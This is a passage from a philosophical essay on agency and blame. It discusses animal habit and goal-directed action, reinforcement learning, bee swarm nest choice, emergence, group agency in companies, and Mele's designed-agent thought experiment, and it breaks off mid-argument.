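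But breaking the loop doesn't prove that a wasp knows what the inspection is for. A simple program could include the rule "after five inspections, skip the next one". Baerends and his future wife found better evidence of flexibility in wasps that look after several nests at once. A wasp visits each nest without prey, and what she finds there affects how many caterpillars she brings later that day and even the next. They confirmed this by changing the number of caterpillars in plaster nests. An automatic door has no such memory, although the wasp could still be following a fixed rule about how much food to bring.

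Keijzer suspects that the story persists partly because the experimenter seems to have complete control over the wasp. He cites an experiment in which moving shapes stopped seeming alive to viewers who could start the display themselves. If he is right, the wasp in the story looks like a machine mainly because the experimenter appears to be controlling her.

### The rat and the pellet

We can test whether an animal does something for the sake of the result by changing what the result is worth to the animal and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Goal-directed action* depends on what the system expects an act to bring about and on what that outcome is now worth to it. *Stimulus-response behaviour* is behaviour that a cue triggers, whatever its outcome is now worth to the system.

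The same movement can be a reflex or a choice. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of switching on a light. You may press the switch because you want to read, or because you always press it when you enter a dark room. If you press it out of habit, you may keep doing so after the switch has broken.

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that separates the two in rats. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe the design:

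1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain. The other kind also arrives, but whether or not they press.
2. The experimenters take the lever away. They let each rat eat one of the two kinds of pellet and then make it ill, until it refuses to eat that kind. For some rats this is the pellet they worked for, and for others it is the free one.
3. The lever comes back, but pressing it no longer produces anything.

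According to Nelson, the rats had earned 100 pellets before the illness, the first 50 at one per press and the other 50 at one per nine presses on average. In the final test, rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats that had developed an aversion to the free pellets.

Both groups had been ill and had eaten both kinds of pellet in the same box, so neither a general upset nor a dislike of the box can explain the difference. Because no pellets arrived during the test, the rats couldn't discover by pressing the lever that it now led to something nasty. They must have combined what they had learned on one occasion, that the lever produced this pellet, with what they had learned on another, that this pellet was no longer worth having.

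This is more than the bacterium *A. brasilense* does when it stops swimming towards a chemical that no longer feeds it, because the rat responds to the value of a pellet that isn't there, and the bacterium to whether the chemical is feeding it now.

In *Actions and Habits* (2018), Dickinson and Perez analyse goal-directed action as the product of a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it. Some philosophers would object to attributing beliefs to a rat. Donald Davidson, as Pollon notes, suggested that animals can't act because they lack language and therefore lack the necessary mental states. But we can see that the rat's pressing was not a mere reflex without settling what a belief is, because a direct link between seeing the lever and pressing it would have been just as strong after the illness as before.

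*The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a lecture on the experiment, points out that the rats pressed less but did not stop. Dickinson suggested that the remaining presses were habitual rather than goal-directed. The lecture concludes that habit and goal-direction are processes, and that both can contribute to the same action.

### From action to habit

After enough training, the illness no longer reduces the rats' pressing. Adams showed this in 1982 with rats that earned a pellet for every press. After 100 pellets, rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than rats that still liked them. After 500, the two groups pressed about equally. The overtrained rats had also learned to dislike the pellets, because they too pressed less once pressing produced pellets again.

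Repetition alone doesn't explain the change. In another of Adams's experiments, rats pressed about 500 times for only 100 pellets. Those that did so in two days still responded to the pellet's value, while those that took ten days did not.

How the rat earns its food also matters. On a *ratio schedule*, each press has a fixed chance of producing a pellet, so a rat that presses twice as often gets about twice as much food. On an *interval schedule*, a new pellet becomes available only after some time has passed. If the wait averages a minute, the rat earns about one pellet a minute whether it presses 20 or 40 times a minute. According to *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015), the behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner started using interval schedules because he was running out of home-made pellets one Saturday afternoon and wondered whether he had to reward every press.

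In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues gave ratio-trained and interval-trained rats the same chance of a pellet per press, but only the ratio-trained rats pressed less after the pellet lost its value. Dickinson proposed that goal-directed control depends on the animal experiencing that pressing more brings more food. An interval schedule weakens that connection. An overtrained rat stops experiencing it, because it always presses at the same high rate and never finds out what happens when it presses less.

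This seems a better explanation than the amount of practice, and it also fits an apparent exception. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that well-practised rats remained sensitive to the value of their food. Their rats could make several responses and earn more than one reward, and Nelson reports that Dickinson and others suggested such variety preserves the animal's sense that its actions affect what it gets.

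Psychologists have had much more trouble producing habits in people by overtraining. Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported in 2009 that people trained for three days to press buttons for snacks kept pressing for a snack even after eating their fill of it, while people trained for one day pressed less. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to outcomes, including two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment.

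People make mistakes that look habitual. Nelson quotes a man who set out to fetch his car, passed through the back porch, and stopped to put on his boots and gardening jacket. But such mistakes may not need much practice. *Action Slips* reports experiments in which people did worse when an old response conflicted with the right one, even after only a little training. The effect disappeared in a version that devalued the outcome. These results fit poorly with the theory that a separate habit system slowly takes over.

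Human habits may also be easy to miss because people can usually override them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had volunteers practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols, then swapped the keys for some of the symbols. People who had practised for days chose the new keys when they had enough time, but often pressed the old ones when they had to answer very quickly. Researchers may therefore miss a habit if their laboratory tests give people time to think.

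### Stored values and models

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, describe two ways to choose an action that correspond roughly to habit and goal-directed action. A *model-free* system stores a single value for each action, based on how much reward it has brought in the past. A *model-based* system stores what each action leads to and works out the action's value when it has to choose.

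Suppose a rat can press a lever, which produces a sugar pellet 80 per cent of the time, or pull a chain, which produces a grain pellet 50 per cent of the time. Each pellet is worth 10 to the rat. After enough experience, both systems assign the lever a value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the chain a value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so both select the lever.

Now the rat eats sugar away from the lever and falls ill, so sugar becomes worth 0. The model-based system recalculates the lever's value as 0.8 × 0 = 0. The chain is still worth 5, so the system chooses the chain at once. The model-free system still has a value of 8 stored for the lever, because nothing bad has happened after a press, so it chooses the lever.

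The model-free system can update the stored value of pressing only when the rat presses. Suppose each press moves that value a tenth of the way towards the value of what the press brought. If each press brings sugar worth 0, or no pellet, the stored value falls from 8 to 7.2, then 6.5, 5.8, 5.2 and 4.7. After the fifth press, the chain has the higher value. The value of pressing would fall just as fast in a rat that still liked sugar, if no pellets arrived. This is why Adams and Dickinson tested the rats without pellets and compared two groups. Any difference between the groups then had to come from what the rats already knew.

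The example makes the contrast clear, but it can't fully explain rats' behaviour. Perez and Dickinson point out that theories of this kind treat the chance of reward as the main influence on goal-directed action, but the 1983 experiment held that chance constant and still found a difference. In their own model, the goal-directed system tracks how closely the rates of pressing and reward vary together over recent memory. The habit system tracks the chance of reward, and the strengths of the two systems add together.

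### Planning as a mechanism

The goal-directed rat isn't rigid in the sense of the original complaint. After the illness, it treats the same lever differently because the food's value to it has changed. But its planning is also a process in its brain, and experimenters can turn it off. In *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau studied two neighbouring parts of the rat's frontal cortex. As Nelson describes the results, rats with damage to one part ignored the food's value even after brief training, while rats with damage to the other stayed goal-directed even after long training. In a later experiment, shutting down the second part in rats that already had the habit restored their goal-directed behaviour.

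The experiments show that the difference between habit and planning is real and has physical causes. A rat can respond to what its food is worth even though its brain produces the response. A sceptic could conclude that the planning rat is merely running a more complicated program, but the objection is now to the existence of any program, rather than to rigidity. An explanation of how the rat plans is no more reason to deny that it does so than the explanation of how MENACE learns was to deny that it learns.

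A smaller worry about rigidity still remains, because planning relies on values that the planner isn't reconsidering. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, discuss rats that became ill once after drinking sugar water. In several earlier experiments, such rats kept pressing the lever for sugar as usual until they tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Rescorla, however, found that rats worked less for the bad food without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues attribute the difference to how close an action is to the food. When their rats had to perform two actions in sequence, illness immediately reduced the second action, but it reduced the first only after another taste.

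So a rat can plan with an out-of-date value, just as it can keep a habit that is no longer useful. People can do the same, for example when they work for years towards a job they would no longer enjoy. How flexible behaviour is therefore depends on which changes can affect it, and how directly. The wasp's provisioning depends on the state of her nests, and the rat's pressing can depend on what it has learned about its food. A person can also change what she does because someone tells her that the food belongs to somebody else.

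Something similar holds for the idea that an action comes from within. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved simple simulated agents that move left or right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each agent had up to eight on-off units: two sensors, two motors and four hidden units between them. They calculated which units had caused each movement, then traced the causes of those causes back through as many as 15 time steps. The hidden units played a larger part in directly causing movements in agents with one sensor than in agents with two. This makes sense because an agent with one sensor needs more memory to tell a small block from a large one.

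Although these agents followed fixed rules with no element of chance, and the researchers could read everything inside them, the researchers could still measure how much of a movement's cause was internal. However, an internal cause isn't enough to make a movement a choice, or a Parkinson's tremor would be one. The case for choice is stronger in the rat because the internal cause of its pressing changes with the value of the result.

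### Skinner, Chomsky and Dretske

Skinner thought that experiments on animals undermined the ordinary idea of agency. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he argued that consequences select behaviour much as natural selection shapes species. Animals and people both repeat behaviour that has been rewarded. He claimed that we invent an inner agent to explain behaviour whose causes we can't see, and that we give people most credit when those causes are hardest to see. As science finds the causes in the environment, he argued, credit and blame should move there.

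Skinner's point about credit is partly true, since finding an environmental cause for what someone did sometimes lowers the credit we give them, but not always. We admire a student's essay less after learning that her tutor dictated it. But if a woman gives her neighbours a room because their house has burned down, the fire is an environmental cause of what she does, and knowing about it makes us think better of her. The tutor's dictation replaces the student's own thinking, whereas the fire gives the woman a reason to act. Skinner's argument works only if both causes affect credit in the same way.

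The linguist Noam Chomsky had already attacked the theory's scientific claims in his 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*. "Stimulus" and "response" have fairly clear meanings in a laboratory, where the experimenter can point to the light and count the presses, but Chomsky argued that they lose that clarity elsewhere. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch", or that it clashes with the wallpaper, or that it hangs too low. Skinner could call each remark a response to a different property of the painting, but we only learn which property was the stimulus from the remark itself.

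If we can always pick a stimulus afterwards, the claim that all behaviour is a reaction to stimuli fits every possible behaviour and doesn't imply that any of it is rigid. Adams and Dickinson tested a version that could be false, in which reward merely strengthens a link between the lever and pressing it. This version failed for rats with little training but fits overtrained rats well.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske accepted that behaviour has physical causes and asked how reasons could be among them. He distinguished the *triggering cause* of a movement, which makes it happen now, from the *structuring cause*, which made the system respond to that trigger with that movement. When a room cools and the heater comes on, the cold is the triggering cause. The electrician's work is a structuring cause, because with different wiring the same cold would have turned the heater off.

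Dretske thought that learning could connect an animal's internal states to its movements during its own lifetime, much as an electrician wires a device. Before training, a state of the rat's brain registers the lever but has no particular effect on its paw. After training, that state makes the rat press, because pressing when the lever was there brought food. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain why it now causes pressing. Instinct is different, in his view. Natural selection explains why there are wasps with a certain routine, but nothing this wasp has learned explains why she has it.

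This is a good answer to the idea that a behavior's trigger fully explains it. But Dretske's distinction isn't the same as the one between habit and goal-directed action. The overtrained rat learned to press because pressing brought food, so its own history structured the response, yet it goes on pressing for food it would refuse to eat. We need the devaluation test to find out whether the rat presses less when pressing is no longer worth doing, because its history explains only why pressing was once worth doing.

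### Blame without a fresh choice

People often blame one another for habits, even though a cue triggers a habit regardless of what it will now bring about. Suppose a driver has turned out of her road for ten years without looking for bicycles, because there was no cycle lane. Last month the council opened one, and she knows about it. One morning she turns as usual and hits a cyclist. Most people would blame her, even though she didn't decide to risk his life and would have stopped if she had thought about the lane.

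The simplest explanation is that she made a bad choice earlier. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses cases in which someone does wrong unwittingly because they earlier failed to find something out. Similarly, the driver may have read about the lane and decided not to bother changing her routine. If so, we can trace the blame for the accident to that decision.

Some cases seem to involve no such decision. In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher imagines Alessandra, who leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school takes much longer than she expected, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. Sher thinks she is to blame, even though she never chose to endanger the dog and nothing she did earlier was clearly wrong.

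Michael Zimmerman would disagree. He argues that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance, which requires that they knowingly did wrong at some earlier point. Often they did not, so much ordinary blame for negligence would be unfair. The view is consistent, but few hospitals or patients would accept its implication that a surgeon who leaves a clamp inside a patient because he was thinking about his holiday is blameless, provided he had never knowingly neglected his duties.

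H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, gave a more plausible account of why we may hold people responsible for negligence. On his account, they are responsible if they had the normal capacity to take care and a fair opportunity to use it. Alessandra could have remembered the dog, as she had on other days, and nobody drugged her or hid the car. It is still hard to say what "could have" means when the thought didn't occur to her. But ordinary excuses seem to fit Hart's account, since nobody would blame her if she had forgotten the dog because of a sudden stroke.

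The agency condition therefore can't mean that people can be morally judged only for what they choose at the time. It must also cover omissions, since Alessandra's fault was something she didn't do. The condition still excludes a rock in the car park, which also doesn't let the dog out, because nothing could have prompted the rock to do so.

The argument from guidance is compatible with these cases, because it requires only that a standard *could* guide the behaviour. The driver's turn was habitual, but the danger to cyclists could have led her to change the habit at any time since the lane opened. Overtrained rats can also change a habit when pressing the lever starts to produce food they dislike. If pressing it also hurt a rat in the next cage, we would need one experiment to find out whether that made any difference to the overtrained rats, and another to find out why.

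## How a bee swarm and a company act as one

When a honeybee swarm needs a new home, it usually picks the best one its scouts have found, even though most of its members never look at a nest site. The swarm does this without a brain of its own, whereas a rat that stops pressing its lever has put two facts together in one brain.

### How a swarm chooses a nest

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the old queen and hang in a cluster nearby. A few hundred of the oldest bees scout for cavities, such as hollow trees. A scout that finds one flies back and performs a *waggle dance* on the cluster. She runs forward while waggling her body, circles back and runs again. The run shows other scouts where the site is, and some of them visit it and then dance for it too.

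Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, tested how well swarms choose a home. They worked on Appledore Island in Maine, where there are few trees and therefore few competing nest sites. Bees like a 40-litre box with a small entrance. To avoid making the choice too easy, Seeley and Buhrman first looked for a mediocre box that a swarm would still accept, and found that a 15-litre box worked. Three swarms offered both boxes preferred the large one. When Seeley and Buhrman made the large box less attractive by widening its entrance from 15 to 60 square centimetres, all three swarms settled for the small one, and one took off for it within an hour.

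Five more swarms then each chose between one large box and four small ones. The large box stood in a different position each time, and the people counting scouts did not know where it was. Four of the five swarms chose it. A swarm choosing at random would pick it one time in five, so the chance of exactly four successes is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064. In the first trial, the scouts found the large box last, nearly four hours after one of the small ones. Five trials is not many, and "best" here means what bees prefer. Seeley and Buhrman assumed, reasonably, that the preference helps colonies survive.

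The swarms managed this because scouts dance more for better sites. Over the same four hours in one swarm, scouts danced 43 times for a large box, averaging 37.5 waggle runs per dance, and 13 times for a small one, averaging 14.2. That makes about 1,610 runs for the large box and 185 for the small one, or nearly nine to one. Scouts seem to follow whichever dance they meet, so most recruits go to the better site, and many of them come back and dance for it.

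Each scout judges her own site, and the swarm compares sites through the scouts' competition for recruits, so no bee has to compare them herself. Most bees that visit any site visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. The philosopher Christian List built a computer model of this process with Seeley and Christian Elsholtz. They concluded that the swarm is reliable because scouts rely on one another's dances to decide where to look, but judge for themselves what they find there (List et al., 2009).

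Scouts also discourage rivals from dancing. A scout can butt a dancer with her head while giving a short buzz, and after several of these *stop signals* the dancer usually stops dancing. Seeley and colleagues (2011), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, offered two swarms a pair of identical boxes and painted the scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. While the swarms were undecided, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind* reports that, in a model of the process, the colony got stuck between two sites if scouts gave no stop signals or gave them to everyone.

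The contest ends when enough scouts have gathered at one site, a number biologists call a *quorum*. Scouts then make a piping sound that gets the other bees ready to fly. They also start giving stop signals to dancers for both sites, which probably helps bring all the scouts home before the swarm leaves.

*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes the contest with one equation for each site. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of scouts committed to sites A and B, and *u* the share committed to neither. Then, for site A:

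d*a*/d*t* = γ*u* − α*a* + ρ*ua* − β*ab*

The first term is the rate at which uncommitted scouts find A for themselves. The second is the rate at which A's supporters lose interest, the third is recruitment by dancing, and the last is the effect of stop signals from B's supporters. The equation has no term for a bee that has seen both sites and prefers one.

The swarm's behaviour isn't rigid, because it switched to the small box when the large one got worse. But scouts had to visit the spoiled box before the swarm could respond to the change. The rats that had fallen ill pressed the lever less even before they tasted the pellets again, so their planning was more sophisticated than the swarm's. A swarm without a nest will probably die in winter, so it also has something like a bacterium's norm of survival. If a bacterium is a minimal agent, it's hard to see why a swarm isn't one too, unless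 everything the swarm seems to do is really done by the individual bees.

### What is left for the swarm to do

Philosophers say that a property of a whole *emerges* when the parts lack it. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) follows the philosopher Mark Bedau in distinguishing several kinds of emergence. In a broad sense, even a swarm's weight emerges, because the swarm weighs a kilogram and no bee does. A property is *weakly emergent* if we can derive it from the parts, but only by working through their interactions, for example in a simulation. It is *strongly emergent* if nobody could derive it from the parts even in principle.

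The swarm's choice is not strongly emergent. Seeley and colleagues observed the rules that individual bees follow and derived equations for the swarm from them. These equations predict that the swarm will reach a decision. Strong emergence is controversial partly because good examples are scarce.

But if we can derive everything the swarm does from what the bees do, the swarm's decision may seem to be idle. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this problem about minds and brains, most fully in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). Applied to the swarm, his *exclusion argument* goes like this:

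1. Each bee's take-off has a sufficient cause in what the bees and their surroundings were doing just before.
2. The swarm's decision is not identical to that cause, because many other arrangements of bees would have amounted to the same decision.
3. Take-offs do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets hit the heart at once.
4. So the swarm's decision does not cause the bees to take off.

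Kim accepted that a whole can have causal powers that none of its parts has, as when a swarm bends a twig that no single bee could bend. The argument concerns the swarm's decision, considered as something distinct from the particular bees in their particular places. We could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the second premise and saying that this decision just was this arrangement of bees. The decision would then cause the take-off, but it would add nothing to what the bees did.

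List rejects how the argument identifies causes. In *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), he and Peter Menzies treat a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect. Suppose the quorum is 20 scouts, and 23 are at the box when the swarm gets ready to leave. If one of them had been elsewhere, the exact arrangement of bees would have been different, but the swarm would still have left. If there had been no quorum, the swarm would have stayed. So it was the quorum that made the difference, rather than the exact arrangement of bees.

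This reply also allows that the details sometimes matter. In the one trial where the swarm chose a small box, very few scouts danced for the large box on the second day, even among those that had visited it. Seeley and Buhrman couldn't explain why. The rule that swarms choose the best site they know of explains the four successes, but to explain this failure we would need to know more about those particular scouts.

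Kim could answer that List has only told us which facts are worth mentioning, and that the bees' muscles alone still lift the swarm into the air. That is true, but someone can say that the swarm chose the large box without thinking that the swarm exerted any extra force on the bees. List argues in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019) that agency exists at its own level of description. Choices don't appear in physics, but neither does inflation, and we still believe that inflation is real. He thinks that if our best explanations of what a system does refer to its goals and choices, we have the same kind of reason to believe in those goals and choices as in inflation.

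Dennett defends a similar view in *Real Patterns* (1991) using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game runs on a grid of squares, each either on or off. At every step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A square that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. Under these rules, a pattern of five squares called a *glider* reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps.

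No square ever moves, so in a sense nothing in the game does. But someone who knows about gliders can predict that, if nothing gets in its way, this one will be 100 squares along the diagonal after 400 steps. On a grid of 200 by 200, someone who knows only the rules needs 16 million calculations to predict this, one for each square at each step. Dennett says that a pattern is real if it can be described more efficiently than by listing every square. Talk of gliders passes this test, and so does talk of swarms preferring large cavities with small entrances.

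Which of two descriptions is shorter doesn't depend on who reads them, even if the shorter one helps only creatures who can't do 16 million sums.

### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a stronger claim. He told Quanta Magazine that his theory of *causal emergence* is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real" (*A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, 2017). According to the theory, a description that leaves out detail can sometimes contain more causation than a complete one.

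In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) measures this with *effective information*. Suppose we set a system to each of its possible states equally often. Its effective information is how much, on average, knowing the state we chose reduces our uncertainty about the next state, in bits.

A box has four chambers. Three are connected, and a bee that starts in any of them is equally likely to be in each of the three a minute later. The fourth is sealed, so a bee that starts there stays there. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses a system with this structure as an example.

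We put the bee in each chamber a quarter of the time. A minute later she is again equally likely to be in any of the four, so if we don't know where she started, our uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if we know she started in a connected chamber, and to zero if we know she started in the sealed one. Our average uncertainty when we know her starting chamber is therefore ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, and the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

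Now we group the connected chambers as "open" and call the sealed one "shut". We put the bee in each of these two states half the time. Without knowing where she started, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about where she will be next. Once we know, we have none, because she stays in whichever part she started in. The effective information is 1 bit, 0.19 bits more than before. By Hoel's measure, the description that ignores which open chamber the bee is in has more causal power than the one that includes it.

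The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks this result is an artefact. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, he calls the gain "a normalization issue", because the two calculations describe different experiments. The detailed one puts the bee in each chamber a quarter of the time, and so in the open part three quarters of the time, while the grouped one puts her there half the time. If the grouped calculation also uses three quarters, its effective information is ¾ × log₂(4/3) + ¼ × log₂ 4, which is 0.81 bits, and the gain disappears.

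The grouped description's advantage also disappears if we change the detailed calculation. Suppose we put the bee in the sealed chamber half the time and in each connected chamber a sixth of the time. The detailed description then gives about 1.79 − 0.79 = 1 bit, the same as the grouped one. Each time both descriptions cover the same experiment, they do equally well. In general, the detailed description can't do worse, because anyone who knows which chamber the bee is in also knows whether it is open or shut.

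Hoel and Renzo Comolatti replied in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) that they also find gains with many other measures and with several ways of choosing the interventions. They accept that overall effective information shows no gain if we weight the states by how often they actually occur. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel acknowledges the criticism of uniform interventions and replaces effective information with a measure based on how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects. But his calculations still treat all the states at a given scale as equally likely, so Aaronson could presumably raise the same objection.

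Even a genuine gain might not show that the whole has causal powers of its own. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, points out that nobody can put the bee in the open part without putting her in some particular chamber. He concludes that Hoel's measure identifies when a coarse description explains and predicts better, and that it is best understood as a way of finding Dennett's real patterns. This seems right. To count as an agent, the swarm needs a pattern of behaviour that depends on how good the sites are, but it doesn't need causal powers that the bees lack.

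### Three directors and a net

A company is also made of smaller agents, but its members can argue about what it should do. Suppose a company runs a quarry above the hiker's path and its three directors are deciding whether to hang a net across the slope. They agree that the company should do so if the slope is dangerous and a net would hold the rocks, and not otherwise. They disagree about the facts:

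| | Is the slope dangerous? | Would a net hold? | Should we hang one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Petra | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. Most of the board think the slope is dangerous and most think a net would hold, yet most are against hanging one. This is called the *discursive dilemma*. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. A majority may find that there was a contract, and a majority may find that the defendant broke it, yet a majority may also find that he owes nothing.

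If the directors vote only on whether to hang a net, the company won't hang one and won't be able to give a good reason for its decision. If they vote on the two factual questions instead and accept what follows, the company will hang a net that two of its three directors oppose.

A cleverer voting rule won't solve the problem. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no procedure can do all of the following:

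- accept any consistent set of views that each member might hold;
- give every member equal weight;
- settle each question by the members' views on that question alone, and in the same way for every question;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

*Group Agency* (2011) concludes that a group which wants consistent views must sometimes take a view that its members' opinions on that question don't support, and can even take one that they all reject. Suppose the directors add a third condition, that the company can afford the net. Ines now doubts only this, Omar still doubts only that a net would hold, and Petra still doubts only that the slope is dangerous, so all three oppose the net. But if the board votes on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the company decides to hang the net.

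List and Pettit infer that such a group has judgements of its own, though they think a company consists only of its members and the way they are organised. They claim that we can't work out what the company thinks about the net just by asking the directors what they think about it, so we understand the company better by treating it as a single agent with a view.

The vote alone doesn't quite show this. A pocket calculator could combine the three directors' answers and display a result that none of them entered, and nobody would say it had a view about nets. What the company does later makes the inference more convincing. Suppose the board decides in January that the slope is dangerous and tells its insurer. In March it decides that a net would hold. When the cost comes up in June, the directors can't just vote as they feel. They have to hang the net, withdraw one of the earlier judgements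 or admit that the company is contradicting itself. A company that notices and resolves such conflicts is doing something that neither the calculator nor a swarm does.

### Why people blame companies and not swarms

Suppose a swarm moves into the wall of a nursery and its bees fatally sting an allergic child. Nobody blames the swarm. If the quarry company leaves its slope bare and a rock kills the hiker, many people will blame the company. If the swarm and the company are both agents, we need some other difference between them to justify blaming only the company.

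The most promising difference is that moral reasons can enter into a company's decisions. According to Seeley and Buhrman, scouts assess at least six properties of a cavity, including its volume and the size of its entrance. They don't assess whether a child sleeps on the other side of the wall, and they couldn't raise that question by dancing. Ines, however, can tell the board that people walk under the slope, using any evidence she likes. The others can ask questions, change their minds and make the company act on what she said. A moral standard can therefore guide what the company does, as the argument from guidance requires. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit sets similar conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose based on that judgement.

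Ines's understanding of why the hiker's life matters can count as the company's, because she is using the company's own procedure for making decisions. MENACE's operator could notice the six-year-old's tears, but that didn't make MENACE sensitive to them, because the operator has to break the instructions to let her win. If the founders had written a charter that forbade the board to consider anything except cost, the company would be much more like MENACE. Blame would then fall on the founders and on any directors who went along with the charter. This seems plausible, and it means that some companies may be fitting targets of blame while others are not.

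Blaming a company is often just a quick way of blaming people in it. If Omar had hidden a report on the state of the slope, it would be wrong to blame the company and excuse him. But suppose the three directors vote only on the net, as in the table, and reject it. Petra had good but misleading evidence that the slope was safe. Omar had equally good evidence that a net would break. Ines voted for the net. When the rock kills the hiker, each of them has an excuse. Yet the company did nothing, even though a majority of its directors accepted each of the two claims that together required a net.

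Someone who thinks only people are to blame will say the directors should have noticed the conflict or chosen a better way of voting. That may be true of these three, who could have discussed their views with each other. It is less convincing when a company has thousands of employees and its procedures date from before any of them joined.

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep. The bridge had no light to show the captain that they were open. Captains had asked for one, but managers had turned them down. The official inquiry found fault at every level of the company, but the company escaped conviction for manslaughter because English law at the time required the prosecution to prove that a senior individual was guilty of it, and it couldn't. Parliament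 changed the law in 2007 so that a court can convict a company for a gross failure in how its senior managers organised its work.

Several individuals were at fault in this case, so it doesn't show that a company can be to blame when nobody in it is. But it does suggest that their separate faults may not fully explain what went wrong. The captains' requests gave the company a reason to fit the light, and the company had a way of considering those requests but did it badly.

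A more sceptical view is that corporate blame is a useful fiction. We talk as if the company were guilty because this makes companies more careful, just as the Sonning jury put a deodand on a train to make the railway pay. On this view, blaming the company doesn't show that it is really blameworthy, any more than the deodand showed that the train was.

This explains fines quite well. A fine can work as a price, and a company that cares only about money will respond to it. But blaming a company also means telling it what it did wrong and demanding that it treat this as a reason to change. That is useful only if the company can take in the complaint and act on it, so there is no point in blaming a swarm or a train. Once a company can do this, it is less clear what the fiction is supposed to be. Pettit suggests that blame may partly create the capacity it presupposes, as when parents hold a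 teenager responsible before he is quite ready, to help him become ready. In such cases the blame begins as something of a pretence but may stop being one as the capacity develops.

### A company feels nothing

All of this faces a serious objection. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, is supposed to have complained that a company has no soul to damn and no body to kick. If we blame a man for the hiker's death, we normally want him to feel guilty, but the company can't feel anything. A fine hurts its shareholders and perhaps its employees, many of whom had nothing to do with the slope.

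In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply that a company can have something that does the job of guilt. It can accept that it did wrong, treat this as important even when doing so is expensive, compensate the victims and change its ways. They think this is enough to make it a fitting target of blame. Whether it is depends on what blame is for. If we blame the company in order to get it to acknowledge the wrong and put things right, it can give us what we ask for. If we want it to suffer for what it did, it can't, and no apology from its press office will help. (Whether a moral agent must be conscious is a question for the section on the agents that broke into Hugging Face.)

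The lack of feeling makes a clearer difference to what we owe a company. List argues in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018) that the group agents we know of are probably not conscious, and that their interests therefore don't matter for their own sake as a person's do. Someone who embezzles from the quarry company wrongs its owners and staff. If all of them agreed to wind the company up and nobody else lost by it, no one would have grounds to complain on its behalf. A company may therefore be an agent that can do wrong but can't be wronged, which Floridi thought only a god could be.

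## Whether a designed person can be blamed

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a goddess, Diana, who designs a person. She lives in a deterministic universe and knows its present state and all its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg), atom by atom, inside a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks things over, judges that a certain act is best and does it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

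Mele doesn't say what the act is, so suppose Ernie is the adult on the ledge and the act is throwing the rock at the hiker. His behavior isn't rigid like a reflex, because he would have waited if anyone had been watching, though Diana knew nobody would be. She could predict everything he did, but so could a goddess who had no part in making him, and that goddess's knowledge would hardly excuse him. The remaining objection to blaming him is that someone else settled what he would choose.

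### From Ernie to everyone

Stories like this one support a short argument. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give its general form, which for Ernie comes to this:

1. Ernie is not morally responsible for throwing the rock.
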